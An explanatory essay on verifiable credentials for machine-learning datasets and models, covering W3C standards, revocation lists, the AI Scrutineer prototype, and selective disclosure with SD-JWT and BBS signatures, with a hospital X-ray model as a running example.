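# Verifiable Credentials for Shared Data and Machine-Learning Models, and Their Limits

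## What a verifiable credential is and what checking one establishes

A verifiable credential is a set of claims digitally signed by the party that makes them. Anyone who receives it can check who made the claims and whether they have changed since they were signed. Familiar examples describe people, such as a driving licence, a university degree or a passport. Credentials can also describe things, and in recent years researchers, companies and public bodies have begun to write them for the datasets that go into machine-learning models and for the models themselves.

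They do so because an organisation that relies on a model often cannot look inside it. For example, a hospital buys software for reading chest X-rays. One firm, the collector, gathered X-rays from clinics, and another, the developer, licensed them and trained the model on them. The collector may not pass the X-rays on to the hospital because they are patient records, and the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour) as a trade secret. The hospital still wants to know whether the patients agreed to this use of their images, whether the developer had the right to train a commercial product on them, and whether the model its radiology department now runs is the one the developer tested.

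The first approach was to document datasets and models. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a written account of why and how its makers collected it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short reports on what a model is for and how well it performs on different groups of people. A good datasheet contains far more than a typical credential, but anyone can copy it, change the line about consent and pass it on, and nothing in it ties it to a particular version of the data. A credential makes such changes detectable and ties its claims to one version. It does not establish whether the person who wrote the document was honest, which is most of the difficulty.

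### Digests and signatures

A credential uses two cryptographic tools: hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. SHA-384, a common choice, produces a digest of 384 bits, or 96 printed characters. Changing one pixel in a file of a million X-rays gives a completely different digest. Different files with the same digest must exist, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find a pair. The best general method takes around 2¹⁹² attempts. So for practical purposes, a digest identifies exactly one file, even one that holds several terabytes of images.

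That exactness can be inconvenient, because the digest no longer matches if the developer converts the images to another format, even losslessly. A mismatch also looks the same whether one record was deleted or the whole dataset was replaced.

A digital signature uses a private key *sk*, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key *pk*, which the signer publishes. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "yes" only if someone with *sk* produced *s* from exactly that *m*. Altering one letter of *m* makes the check fail, and without *sk* nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes, though someone who steals *sk* can sign anything. For a dataset with terabytes of images, the signer can put the digest into a short message and sign that, which avoids processing the images again for each signature.

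### The three roles and a sample credential

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2024), a late draft of the main standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes the roles in an exchange of credentials. An issuer makes claims about a subject, signs them and gives the credential to a holder, who keeps it and presents it to a verifier for checking. Each claim consists of a subject, a property and a value, such as *Pat*, *alumnus of*, *Example University*. When the subject is a person, that person is usually also the holder, but the two can differ. For example, an owner can hold a pet's credentials. A dataset also needs someone else to hold its credentials. In the hospital's case, the collector is the issuer, the X-ray collection is the subject, the developer is the holder and the hospital is the verifier.

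A credential for the collection might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | did:web:collector.example |
| Subject | Chest X-ray collection, release 3 |
| Digest of the subject (SHA-384) | 7c1e 09fa … b940 |
| Consent | All patients agreed to the use of their images for training commercial diagnostic software |
| Licence | Commercial training allowed, no redistribution |
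| Number of records | 48,210 |
| Valid until | 31 December 2028 |
| Status | Revocation list 3, position 71,406 |
| Signature | Made with the collector's key no. 1: z58D … umHK |

W3C's format stores these fields in a structured text file. The standard supplies names for the issuer, the subject, the expiry date and the status entry, but not for consent or licence terms, so the collector has to define those and publish the definitions where verifiers can find them. Sporny and colleagues consider this openness an advantage, since anyone can extend the format to a new area without asking permission. But it makes claims harder for the hospital to interpret, because two collectors can both sign a claim named "consent" when one means a signature on a form and the other means a notice on the clinic wall.

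The signature either sits inside the file next to the claims or wraps around the whole file (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0*, 2026). Some signature formats, such as SD-JWT and BBS, also let the holder show certain claims and hide the rest.

### Checking the credential step by step

Checking starts with the issuer field. The entry did:web:collector.example is a decentralized identifier (DID), which leads to the public keys of whoever controls it. Each of the many kinds of DID has its own rules for finding the keys, and did:web is among the simplest. The verifier's software takes the domain name, collector.example, and downloads a small file from a fixed location on that website. The file lists the collector's public keys.

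Trust in this step rests entirely on control of the domain. If the collector goes bankrupt and its domain lapses, the next owner can publish a new key under the old identifier and sign credentials in the old firm's name. The identifier also does not establish that its controller is a reputable imaging company, since anyone who pays the registration fee can control a domain.

The software uses the public key to check the signature over the credential's contents. If anyone has changed 48,210 to 84,210 or extended the expiry date, the check fails. The software also confirms that the required fields are present and that the credential has not expired. The developer will often send the credential inside a presentation, a signed wrapper that can carry several credentials at once. Sporny and colleagues recommend that a presentation be very short-lived and include a challenge from the verifier, so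 that anyone who intercepts it cannot reuse it.

W3C's editor's draft of the data model has a field, relatedResource, in which the issuer lists a file together with its digest. The draft advises using SHA-384 or stronger for the digest. A verifier that uses the file must recompute the digest and report an error if the result differs from the one listed, but this rule applies only to a verifier that retrieves the file. The hospital cannot retrieve the X-rays, so it can check that the signature on their digest is valid but not that the digest matches the images. The developer has the images and can hash them to confirm that it received the collection the collector described.

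The last step is to check whether the collector has revoked the credential, that is, publicly withdrawn it before its expiry date. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes W3C's method. The issuer keeps a string of bits in which each credential has its own position, then compresses the string, signs it and publishes it as a credential. For the sample credential, the verifier downloads list 3, checks its signature and confirms that it covers revocation rather than, say, temporary suspension. The verifier then unpacks the string, checks that it has at least 131,072 entries, and reads the bit at position 71,406. A 0 means that the credential has not been revoked. A 1 means that the issuer has permanently revoked it.

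The list is this long to protect privacy. If each credential had its own status page, the issuer could see who looked at the page and when, and the collector would learn which hospitals were considering the developer's product. A request for a list of 131,072 entries reveals much less. The list takes up only 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if only a handful of the bits are 1. Longley and colleagues have large populations in mind, such as people who show proof of age at a bar, and they concede that the protection weakens when an issuer has few credentials in circulation. An issuer of dataset credentials may have only a dozen, so the standard's other measures probably matter more there. The verifier can keep a stored copy of the list, or the holder can supply the list with the credential so that the verifier never contacts the issuer.

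A 0 in the list may be out of date. If forty patients withdraw their consent in June, the bit stays at 0 until somebody at the collector changes it. A 1 does not imply that the claims were false. Longley and colleagues mention a university that revokes the credential for a degree because of a compromised signing method, while the degree itself remains valid. An issuer can optionally offer the list as it stood on an earlier date, which would let the hospital check whether the credential was in force on the day the developer trained the model.

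### Four questions

If every step the hospital can carry out succeeds, we can work out what it now knows by asking four separate questions: who made the claim, whether the claim is unchanged, whether it concerns this object, and whether it is true.

We can answer the first two questions by checking the signature. If the collector has kept its private key safe, a valid signature shows that whoever controls collector.example signed these claims and that nobody has edited them since. The signer is the collector only if that identifier really belongs to the collector.

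Whether the credential concerns this object depends on a binding, which links it to one particular dataset, model or running system. For the developer, the digest is a very good binding. It is inadequate for the hospital because the hospital cannot hash the X-rays and, more seriously, because it uses a model and the credential contains no claim about any model. The developer could issue a second credential stating "We trained the model with digest *e* on the dataset with digest *d*." Sporny and colleagues would call its claims self-asserted, because the developer is both issuer and holder. The signature would prove that the developer made the statement, but not that the statement is true, since a developer that had quietly added ten thousand images from the web could sign the same sentence. And if the hospital sends its images to the developer's servers and never receives the weights, it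 cannot compute *e* either.

Sporny and colleagues write, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." They distinguish verification, which establishes whether a credential is authentic and current, from validation, in which the verifier applies its own rules to decide whether to rely on a given issuer for a given claim. The standard does not specify how to perform validation. Verifiers also choose which issuers to trust, whether by reputation, shared membership in a scheme, or a vetting body's list. In the data model, trust does not automatically pass along a chain, so a hospital can trust the developer without accepting the collector.

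How much a verifier must rely on the issuer varies from claim to claim. Anyone who has the file can count its records. The collector grants the licence, so signing that claim comes close to making it true, as long as the collector owned the rights. Consent is harder to check, because it depends on what thousands of people agreed to in a clinic, and no computation on the images can recover that. The data model has an evidence field in which an issuer can describe what it checked before signing, for example that it examined documents in person. This helps a verifier judge how careful the issuer was, but it is still the issuer's own account, under the same signature.

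A signature on a consent claim is useful because it leaves lasting evidence of who made the claim. If the claim is false, the collector that signed it cannot say afterwards that a reseller altered the text, and the hospital can take the signed claim to a regulator or a court. That may be enough for many purposes. But the signature only helps assign blame after someone discovers the falsehood, and the credential does nothing to help them discover it.

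### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

When a claim describes the file itself, two more cryptographic tools let the hospital check the claim without relying on the issuer, even if the file stays secret.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret dataset or model without revealing it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) write it as *com* = Commit(*m*; *ρ*), where *m* is the secret and *ρ* is a fresh random value. The scheme has to be hiding, which means that *com* leaks nothing about *m*, and binding, which means that nobody can feasibly open the same *com* to two different secrets. An ordinary digest is binding but not hiding, because anyone who can guess the file can hash the guess and compare. This is a real danger when the secret is one patient's short record. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that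 uses a private model to approve or deny claims, and might switch to another model after an auditor has passed the first. If the insurer had to publish a commitment at the audit, its customers could check later decisions against it.

The customers cannot open the commitment, however, so the insurer needs a way to prove facts about its contents. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Formally, a relation *R* specifies which secret witnesses *w* make which public statements *x* true, and the prover has to convince the verifier that it has a *w* with (*x*, *w*) in *R*. For the X-rays, *x* might be "the collection inside *com* has 48,210 records", and *w* would be the collection together with *ρ*. Completeness means that if the pair is in *R* and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that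 a prover without a suitable *w* cannot get the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability. Luck and colleagues use a stronger version, knowledge soundness, in which acceptance implies that the prover has such a *w*. Zero knowledge means that the messages between the two sides reveal only that a suitable *w* exists.

Such a proof removes only the need to trust the prover about *x*. The relation must also be one that a computer can evaluate, such as the number of records or a model's accuracy on a given set of test images. A computer cannot evaluate whether patients consented. One could require each record to carry the patient's digital signature and prove that all the signatures are valid, but then the hospital would need to know who gave the patients their keys. The problem of the object also returns, because a developer could commit to one collection, prove that it has desirable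 properties, and train on another, unless a further proof covers the training.

### Where the W3C standards stand

Version 2.0 of the data model became a W3C Recommendation, the consortium's term for a finished web standard, in May 2025. Van der Hiel (2025) announced it for W3C on 15 May, along with related documents, including the status list. Two other related specifications were not ready by then. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the one for checking a credential's structure lacked two independent implementations, and the one for BBS signatures had to wait for the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, to finalise the underlying scheme. Both were still candidates for Recommendation in August 2026, according to *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026).

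W3C (2026) announced a working draft of version 2.1 on 9 April 2026, though version 2.0 remains the Recommendation. Alkhraishi and colleagues also list several new specifications in preparation. One would standardise how to state that an organisation recognises an issuer for a particular kind of credential. In another, the issuer publishes an indexed list of compact fingerprints as an extra safeguard for credentials already in circulation, in case an attacker later breaks the signing keys, for instance with a quantum computer. This would be of some use to a hospital that keeps a model in service for ten years. None of the listed specifications defines terms for datasets or models, so anyone who wants credentials for those has to supply the vocabulary.

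## AI Scrutineer, a system of credentials for datasets and models

Researchers at Cardiff University and the University of Notre Dame wrote a small vocabulary of this kind in 2021. Their system, AI Scrutineer, gives a machine-learning model a signed list of its components, which people who use the model can read on a web page. It never went beyond a laboratory prototype, but the researchers published enough detail for us to trace a claim from the person who signs it to the person who relies on it, and to find where the signature stops helping.

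### A credential for a dataset

The work began with data shared between scientists. *Certifying Provenance of Scientific Datasets with Self-sovereign Identity and Verifiable Credentials* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2020) starts from a finding that researchers reuse less shared data than expected, perhaps because they have few ways to check its quality. Some of what they would want to know can't be seen in the files. For instance, one team collected pictures of faces from Google Images and YouTube to study facial weakness, and had neurologists review them. Anyone who downloads those pictures has to take the review on trust.

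The sample credential in the 2020 paper has two entries, the dataset's digest and the line "Data Ethically Sourced: YES". The easiest way to use it would be to sign it and put it in the download package with the public key. Barclay and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this approach. A forger could make a package with a false claim, sign it with their own key and include the matching public key, and every check would succeed. And if the publisher of a set of voice recordings later discovered that some of the speakers had never agreed, the copies people had already downloaded would still carry the signed "YES".

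A did:web identifier stops a forger because the verifier fetches the key from the publisher's own website. The researchers tried this with a domain name for an invented university, UniOfScience. To deal with outdated copies, they needed a way to check at any moment whether the credential was still valid. They used a software agent, an ordinary program without AI that has a network address and a digital wallet for keys and credentials. The download package contains the agent's address. When a user requests proof, the agent presents the credential, and the user's software runs the usual checks, including the one for revocation. The researchers built a prototype on a commercial platform from the company Evernym and reported that it worked as designed.

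### A bill of materials for a model

A year later the same five researchers extended the scheme to models. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, borrowed the bill of materials from manufacturing, where it lists the parts and sub-assemblies of a product. Software companies keep such lists too, so that when someone finds a security hole in a library, they can tell which products contain it. The researchers wanted the same for a doctor whose diagnostic model rests on a bad dataset. (The journal version, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2023), appeared in *Concurrency and Computation*.)

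AI Scrutineer has three agents, which correspond to the issuer, holder and verifier of a credential. The publisher, who releases the model, fills in the bill of materials. The publisher's agent signs it and issues it as a credential to the model's agent, and can then shut down. The model's agent has to keep running at a known address for as long as anyone might ask about the model. The scrutineer agent queries it on behalf of the practitioner, the doctor or other professional who uses the model and probably has no credential software.

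The practitioner only has to open a web page, for example by scanning a QR code that came with the model. The scrutineer agent then contacts the model's agent, requests the bill of materials, checks it and displays the contents. The page shows a diagram linking the model to its datasets and the people who worked on it, with details of each underneath. A green tick means the information comes from a credential that the publisher signed and nobody has altered since.

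The existing formats for software did not suit models well, so the researchers wrote a very simple one of their own. (Industry formats have since gained fields for models and datasets.) The researchers' format has a name, version and time for the list itself, along with the following entries.

| Component | What the entry contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, description, version, web address | Version 1.0 |
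| Dataset | Name, role, web address, verifier, claim | UCI Census Income Dataset; training; verifier at 192.168.1.68:6060; "endorsement" |
| Contributor | Name, role, email address, verifier, claim | Mary Morgan; programmer; verifier at 192.168.1.68:6070; "endorsement" |

The verifier and claim fields link the model to the credentials of its parts. The scrutineer agent can use the address in the dataset's entry to request the credential named "endorsement" from the agent there. In the design, these addresses are DIDs, so the software can follow the whole supply chain down and check a signature at each level. In the published format, they are private network addresses such as 192.168.1.68, which lead nowhere or to an unrelated machine outside the researchers' own network.

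### The trial

Barclay and colleagues tried the system out on a demonstration that Google had published for its Model Card Toolkit, a program that helps developers write model cards. The demonstration uses TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, to train a small model on the UCI Census Income dataset, a standard teaching set for predicting from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers added code that copied the model's name, description and version from the toolkit into the bill of materials. They entered the dataset and contributor details by hand, and some of this information was simulated. The publisher's agent then signed and issued the bill of materials, and the web page displayed it with its green tick.

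The parts fit together, and a developer can add a signed bill of materials to an existing training pipeline without much extra paperwork. This is useful evidence that the system is feasible, but the agents were processes on a single computer. In real use, somebody would have to keep an agent running for years for every model and every dataset, and a model may draw on hundreds of datasets. The researchers acknowledge that they had not worked out how to deploy the system or run it at scale.

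They also did not test it with users, leaving that to future work. This matters because a doctor, for example, could easily take a green tick next to "UCI Census Income Dataset" to mean that someone has checked the data and found it sound. In his doctoral thesis, *Providing Verifiable Oversight for Scrutability, Assurance and Accountability in Data-driven Systems*, Barclay (2022) specifies that the software verifies the statements about a dataset and not their content. Only a study with practitioners could show whether they would notice the difference.

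The thesis includes a review of the design by three anonymous colleagues, who each spent between half an hour and an hour reading a document about it and commenting on three design decisions. They broadly approved, though one asked whether the system would scale. One reviewer knew nothing about this kind of credential beforehand. The review provides modest support for the architecture, but no evidence about whether the web page helps anyone choose a better model.

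### What the signed list leaves unbound

The 2020 credential contained a digest of the dataset, and the 2021 paper repeats that example. That paper's bill of materials, however, has no digest field. It identifies the model by name, version and web address, and the dataset only by name and web address. The more elaborate format in Barclay's thesis has no digest field either.

Suppose the developer of the hospital's X-ray software signs a bill of materials that lists "Chest X-ray collection" and the address where the collector describes it. If the collector then replaces release 3 with release 4, the signature is still valid, but the entry now points to data the developer never used. Similarly, if the developer retrains the model and ships the new weights without changing the version number, the hospital's page looks the same and still shows the tick, although the list describes the old model.

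Following the link to the dataset's own credential only partly helps. That credential may contain a digest, but the bill of materials does not specify which credential the agent should present. If the agent holds a new credential for release 4, the scrutineer will receive the digest of release 4 and have no reason to object.

Adding digests would be easy. If the publisher signed a list containing the digest *d* of the dataset and the digest *e* of the weights, anyone with either file could confirm that it is the one the publisher meant.

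That would still not show that the weights came from the data. The claim that matters has the form

*w* = Train(*D*, *c*, *r*)

where *w* is the weights, *D* the data, *c* the training code with its settings, and *r* the random choices made along the way. A signature over *d* and *e* leaves this as the publisher's own word, like the developer's self-asserted credential for the X-ray model. An inspector could in principle run the training again and compare, but this takes the data, the code, a record of *r* and a great deal of computing, and even then small numerical differences between machines can change the weights. ZkAudit, a later system, uses zero-knowledge proofs to tackle this problem.

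The format in the thesis labels its list of components "known dependencies" because a supplier may have others that it does not disclose. Barclay uses the example of Aurora, a health-advice chatbot built on Google's Dialogflow service. He assumes that Google will not issue credentials for its models, so their entries describe the models but provide no way to verify them. A hospital would often encounter such entries, since many commercial products contain a large company's general-purpose model.

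Even a complete list would leave out much of what determines a model's behaviour. Barclay showed the idea to a panel of people who work with data, and most liked it. One senior researcher objected that knowing a model was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, reveals little about what it learned or what goal its makers set for it. The researcher compared this to the bill of materials for a circuit board, which lists the parts but not how they fit together.

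### When a dataset is discredited after training

The strongest argument for live credentials over a signed document is that the facts may change after the model is in use. Barclay's thesis cites hastily built systems for predicting the condition of COVID-19 patients from chest scans. Some used public datasets in which the scans of healthy people came from children. A model trained on such data can score well by telling children from adults, then fail on adult patients.

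Suppose this happens to the X-ray collection. The collector issues its credential in March, the developer trains the model in April, and the hospital opens the web page in May and sees only green ticks. In October a researcher finds that 900 of the 48,210 images are labelled as healthy adults but show children. The collector revokes the credential, and the revocation is added to a record that verifiers check. In Barclay and colleagues' system, this record is on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.

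The next time the hospital opens the page, the scrutineer agent fetches the bill of materials, which is still valid, and then requests the endorsement from the dataset's agent. This time the proof fails, and the page can display a warning. The developer doesn't have to do anything or even know about the problem, whereas a datasheet that the hospital saved in May would not have updated itself. Barclay and colleagues stress this advantage because some publishers will never update what they say about an old model.

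The warning reaches the hospital only if the developer listed the dataset with a working link, the dataset's agent is still running, the collector is willing to revoke a credential for its own product, and somebody at the hospital looks. The page runs its checks when a person opens it, so a hospital that checked the model at purchase and never returned would miss the warning. Tools for software bills of materials do better because they monitor lists of newly discovered vulnerabilities and notify the owners of affected products. Similar notifications could be built on top of AI Scrutineer. The researchers describe revocation as part of the design but do not report a trial of it.

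And the warning does not change the model. During training, the software repeatedly adjusts the weights by a rule such as

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*; *x*)

where *x* is a batch of images, *L* measures the model's error on them and *η* sets the size of the step. Each batch with a mislabelled child in it moved the weights a little, and every later step started from where they had ended up. Revoking the credential alters an entry in a register. The model gives the same answers to the same X-rays the next morning as it did the day before. To take out what it learned from the 900 images, the developer would have to train it again without them, or use one of the approximate methods for making a model "unlearn" data, whose success is hard to confirm.

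The hospital also cannot tell from the warning how much harm the images did. They make up less than 2% of the collection, so the effect could be negligible, or it could fall mainly on one group of patients. The revocation also does not include a reason, and wrong labels call for a different response from a stolen signing key. Switching the model off can also do harm. Barclay and colleagues cite an account by USAID, the American aid agency, of what happened after South Africa introduced a data protection law in 2013. Nobody was sure whether machine-learning systems already in use complied with the law, and essential services stopped, including the distribution of medicines for chronic conditions. A useful warning would therefore need to give the reason for the revocation and identify the records it concerns, but the published format has no room for either.

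### How far to trust the publisher

All of this assumes, as Barclay and colleagues acknowledge, that the practitioner trusts the publisher to provide accurate information about the model. They argue that this trust assures the practitioner that the page is accurate and up to date. That does not follow, because an honest publisher can still be wrong. It usually copies what it knows about a dataset from wherever it obtained the data.

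The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. Its paper, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), reports that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A developer who copied an incorrect licence from one of those sites and signed it in good faith would produce a credential that passes every check.

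In a follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 4,000 datasets. They found restrictive licences on fewer than a third of them, but more than 80% of the material in the widely used datasets came from sources that forbid commercial use. A dataset's licence can therefore be reported correctly and still mislead the hospital, because the restriction is in the sources' terms. A bill of materials that reached the original sources would reveal the restriction, which supports the researchers' idea of following the chain, but someone at each level would have to record it.

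Errors in the data itself are also common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a newer test that was for years a standard exam for language models, contain an error. These datasets came from capable, reputable groups who would presumably have signed credentials for them without hesitation, and a digest would have bound their signatures to the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

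A chief data officer on Barclay's panel said that companies make "all sorts of proclamations about their data sets" that are not necessarily true, and wanted a trusted third party to inspect the data and sign for it. Another member asked who the verifiers would be, and wanted neither to have them imposed nor to choose them without help. A machine-learning engineer on the panel wondered whether one dataset might need several certificates, since the harm it can do depends on its use. For example, a certificate that the X-ray collection is suitable for training a model for adults would be useless or even harmful in a children's hospital.

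An outside inspector would help with claims that an inspector can check, such as the accuracy of a sample of labels. The credential would then record who checked the claim and what they found, but it would still be only as reliable as the inspection. The trial of AI Scrutineer had no inspector, real or simulated.

### Credentials for the people who built the model

The bill of materials also lists each contributor's name, role and email address, with a link through which the scrutineer can ask for that person's credentials. This could be valuable for the X-ray model, because the hospital would like to know that qualified radiologists labelled the images, and a medical council could confirm it with a signature.

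Barclay and colleagues call this part of the design more controversial, and say it won't be desirable until someone addresses the privacy concerns. If a radiologist appears under the same DID in every project, anyone who collects bills of materials can reconstruct that person's work history. When a model fails, the names of the people who worked most closely on it are on a public page. Because each entry is signed and copied, it remains available after the job ends.

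The researchers suggest that an issuer could revoke the credentials of a contributor who turns out to be unsuitable, just as with a dataset, but this adds a further problem. If a radiologist retires and lets her registration lapse, a live check of her credential would fail and put a warning next to her name, even though her labels are as good as they were. The hospital needs to know whether she was registered on the day she labelled the images, and it can't learn that from her present status.

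The model's agent can reduce the exposure by declining a request or by showing the public less than it shows a business partner. One could also leave individuals out. The later format in Barclay's thesis has no list of contributors and instead names a provider for each component, which can be an organisation. A hospital could then hold a firm responsible, but would have to rely on that firm's word that its radiologists were qualified.

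### What became of the software

AI Scrutineer ran on Hyperledger Aries, an open-source toolkit for exchanging credentials. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Blockchain Pioneers*, the maintainers of Aries asked in April 2025 for the project to be archived because its components had grown into separate projects. ACA-Py, the component on which the researchers built their agents, continues at the OpenWallet Foundation, and the Aries frameworks now support W3C's data model. This support addresses an objection from one of Barclay's reviewers that the platform did not follow the emerging standards.

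The Model Card Toolkit fared worse. Google handed it over to a community project, as codesue announced in *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*. The code was last changed in July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and the repository has been read-only since September 2024. Anyone rebuilding AI Scrutineer today could mostly keep the agents but would need a new way to get the model's details into the bill of materials. A hospital that bought a model with such a page in 2021 would now depend on someone having moved the model's agent to maintained software and kept it at the address in the QR code.

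## Showing part of a dataset credential with SD-JWT and BBS signatures

An ordinary digital signature covers the whole text of a credential, so the holder has to show all of it or none. Suppose the collector's credential for the X-ray collection also names the 23 clinics that supplied the images and gives the number of patients, 11,862. The developer wants to show the hospital the claims about consent and the licence, but would rather hide the clinic names, since a rival could approach the same clinics, and the patient count, which gives some idea of what the collection cost. If the developer deletes those two claims, the signature check fails.

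If the collector signed each claim separately, the developer could pair the consent claim for release 2 with the licence for release 3, unless every signed claim repeated the digest of the collection. Selective disclosure avoids this problem by having the issuer sign all the claims together. The holder can then show some claims and hide the rest, and a verifier can still check the signature. SD-JWT does this with hash functions, and BBS signatures use algebra.

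### Salted digests in SD-JWT

SD-JWT is the simpler method. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define it in a standard that the IETF published in November 2025 as RFC 9901. For each claim that the developer may hide, the collector picks a random value, called a salt, and computes

*d* = Hash(salt, name, value)

Only the digest *d* goes into the file that the collector signs. The collector gives the developer this file along with the salt, name and value of every claim. The developer then passes on the signed file with the salt, name and value of each claim it wants to show.

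| Claim | In the signed file | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer, expiry date | Readable text | Nothing |
| Consent | Digest 9f2c … | Salt, name and value |
| Licence | Digest 41d7 … | Salt, name and value |
| Clinics | Digest c80e … | Nothing |
| Number of patients | Digest 05ba … | Nothing |

The hospital hashes the details it receives and looks for the results among the signed digests. If the developer had changed "no redistribution" to "redistribution allowed", the new digest would not match any of the signed ones.

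The salt prevents the hospital from discovering hidden claims by guessing. If the collector had hashed only names and values, and one of the hidden claims was "ethics approval: yes", the hospital could hash that phrase and "ethics approval: no" and see which digest appears in the file. The patient count would take more guesses, but a laptop can hash every number up to a million in about a second. With a random salt of 128 bits, the minimum that Fett and colleagues recommend, the hospital would have to combine each guess with 2¹²⁸ possible salts. Trying them all for one guess would take around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second.

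Every claim needs its own salt. If the collector used one salt for the whole credential, the developer would reveal it along with the consent claim, and the hospital could again find the patient count by guessing. A salted digest is in effect a commitment that is hiding because of the salt and binding because of the hash function.

Some information still leaks, since the hospital can count the digests. If the collector added a "known defects" claim only to collections with defects, the extra digest would reveal the defects. Fett and colleagues therefore recommend that issuers add decoys, which are random digests that match no claim, when such a claim is absent. The collector can also hash each clinic's name separately. The developer could then give an auditor the names of two clinics to visit and keep the other 21 hidden.

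Anyone who receives an SD-JWT can pass it on, and can remove more claims first. This can be useful in a supply chain, where each firm may want to show the next one less than it received. But a rival that obtained the developer's file could present it as evidence of its own licence. To prevent this, the collector can put the developer's public key in the credential. The developer then signs each presentation together with the intended verifier's name and a one-time number. The hospital has to decide in advance to require this signature, because the rival would leave it off.

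The collector's signature and the digests are the same in every presentation, whichever claims the developer shows. Two hospitals that compare files can tell that they saw the same credential, and so can the collector if a hospital sends it a copy. The collector could issue a batch of credentials, one for each hospital, with fresh salts and keys in each. The hospitals could then no longer match their copies, but the collector would still recognise every one.

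### How BBS signatures work

With BBS, each time the developer shows the credential, it creates a new proof that it has the collector's signature, without revealing the signature itself. Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham introduced the underlying scheme in 2004, and *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026) specifies a modern version.

In outline, the collector combines all the claims into a single point on an elliptic curve and divides that point by a secret number, which nobody else can do. For each presentation, the developer multiplies the result by new random numbers, which disguise the point but preserve the relation that the secret number created. The developer then proves that the disguised point contains the claims shown, without revealing the others.

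The algebra needs only a few facts about these points. Anyone can add two points, or multiply a point by a whole number *k* by adding it to itself *k* times. Anyone who knows *k* can divide by it, because the multiples of a point repeat in a cycle whose length is a known prime. But nobody knows a practical way to compute *k* from the points *S* and *kS* on an ordinary computer.

Let *m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃ and *m*₄ be the claims about consent, licence, clinics and patients, each hashed to a number. The specification fixes public points *P*₁, *Q* and *H*₁ to *H*₄. The collector computes

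*B* = *P*₁ + *tQ* + *m*₁*H*₁ + *m*₂*H*₂ + *m*₃*H*₃ + *m*₄*H*₄

where *t* is a hash of the collector's public key, the public points and a header, a piece of text that every presentation must reveal. The collector has a secret key *x* and derives a second number *e* from *x* and the claims. It then computes

*A* = *B* / (*x* + *e*)

The signature is the pair (*A*, *e*). It takes up 80 bytes whether it covers four claims or four hundred.

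Rearranging gives *xA* = *B* − *eA*. Someone with all the claims can compute the right-hand side but doesn't know *x*. They do have the public key *W* = *xP*₂, where *P*₂ is a fixed point in a second group of points. A pairing is a function *h* that takes one point from each group and lets a factor move between them, so that *h*(*kS*, *T*) = *h*(*S*, *kT*). Therefore *h*(*A*, *W*) equals *h*(*xA*, *P*₂), and the signature is valid if

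*h*(*A*, *W*) = *h*(*B* − *eA*, *P*₂)

For a presentation, the developer picks random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ and sends the hospital three points:

*D* = *r*₂*B*,  *A*′ = *r*₁*r*₂*A*,  *B*′ = *r*₁*D* − *eA*′

Multiplying *xA* = *B* − *eA* by *r*₁*r*₂ gives *xA*′ = *B*′. The hospital can check this without seeing *A*, *B* or *e* by testing whether *h*(*A*′, *W*) = *h*(*B*′, *P*₂).

The hospital also needs to know that *B* contains the consent and licence claims. Since *B* = *D*/*r*₂, the developer can move the hidden claims to the other side of the equation for *B*:

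*P*₁ + *tQ* + *m*₁*H*₁ + *m*₂*H*₂ = (1/*r*₂)*D* − *m*₃*H*₃ − *m*₄*H*₄

The hospital computes the left-hand side from the claims in front of it. The developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows numbers that make the right-hand side match, and that it knows *r*₁ and *e* in the equation for *B*′. To do this, it picks a random mask for each secret number and combines the masks with the same points. It hashes the result together with the three points, the shown claims and a one-time number from the hospital, which gives a challenge *c*. For the patient count, with mask *k*₄, it then sends

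*s*₄ = *k*₄ + *c* · *m*₄

The hospital puts *s*₄ and the responses for the other secrets into the equations and checks that the equations hold. Because *k*₄ is random, *s*₄ is equally likely to be any number, whatever the patient count. The developer has to fix its masks before it learns *c*, so unless it knows the secrets, it has only a negligible chance of finding responses that satisfy the equations.

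The developer must choose new masks for each proof. If the developer used *k*₄ twice, a hospital with both responses could subtract one from the other, divide by the difference between the challenges and obtain *m*₄. The proof is 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden claim, or 336 bytes in this example.

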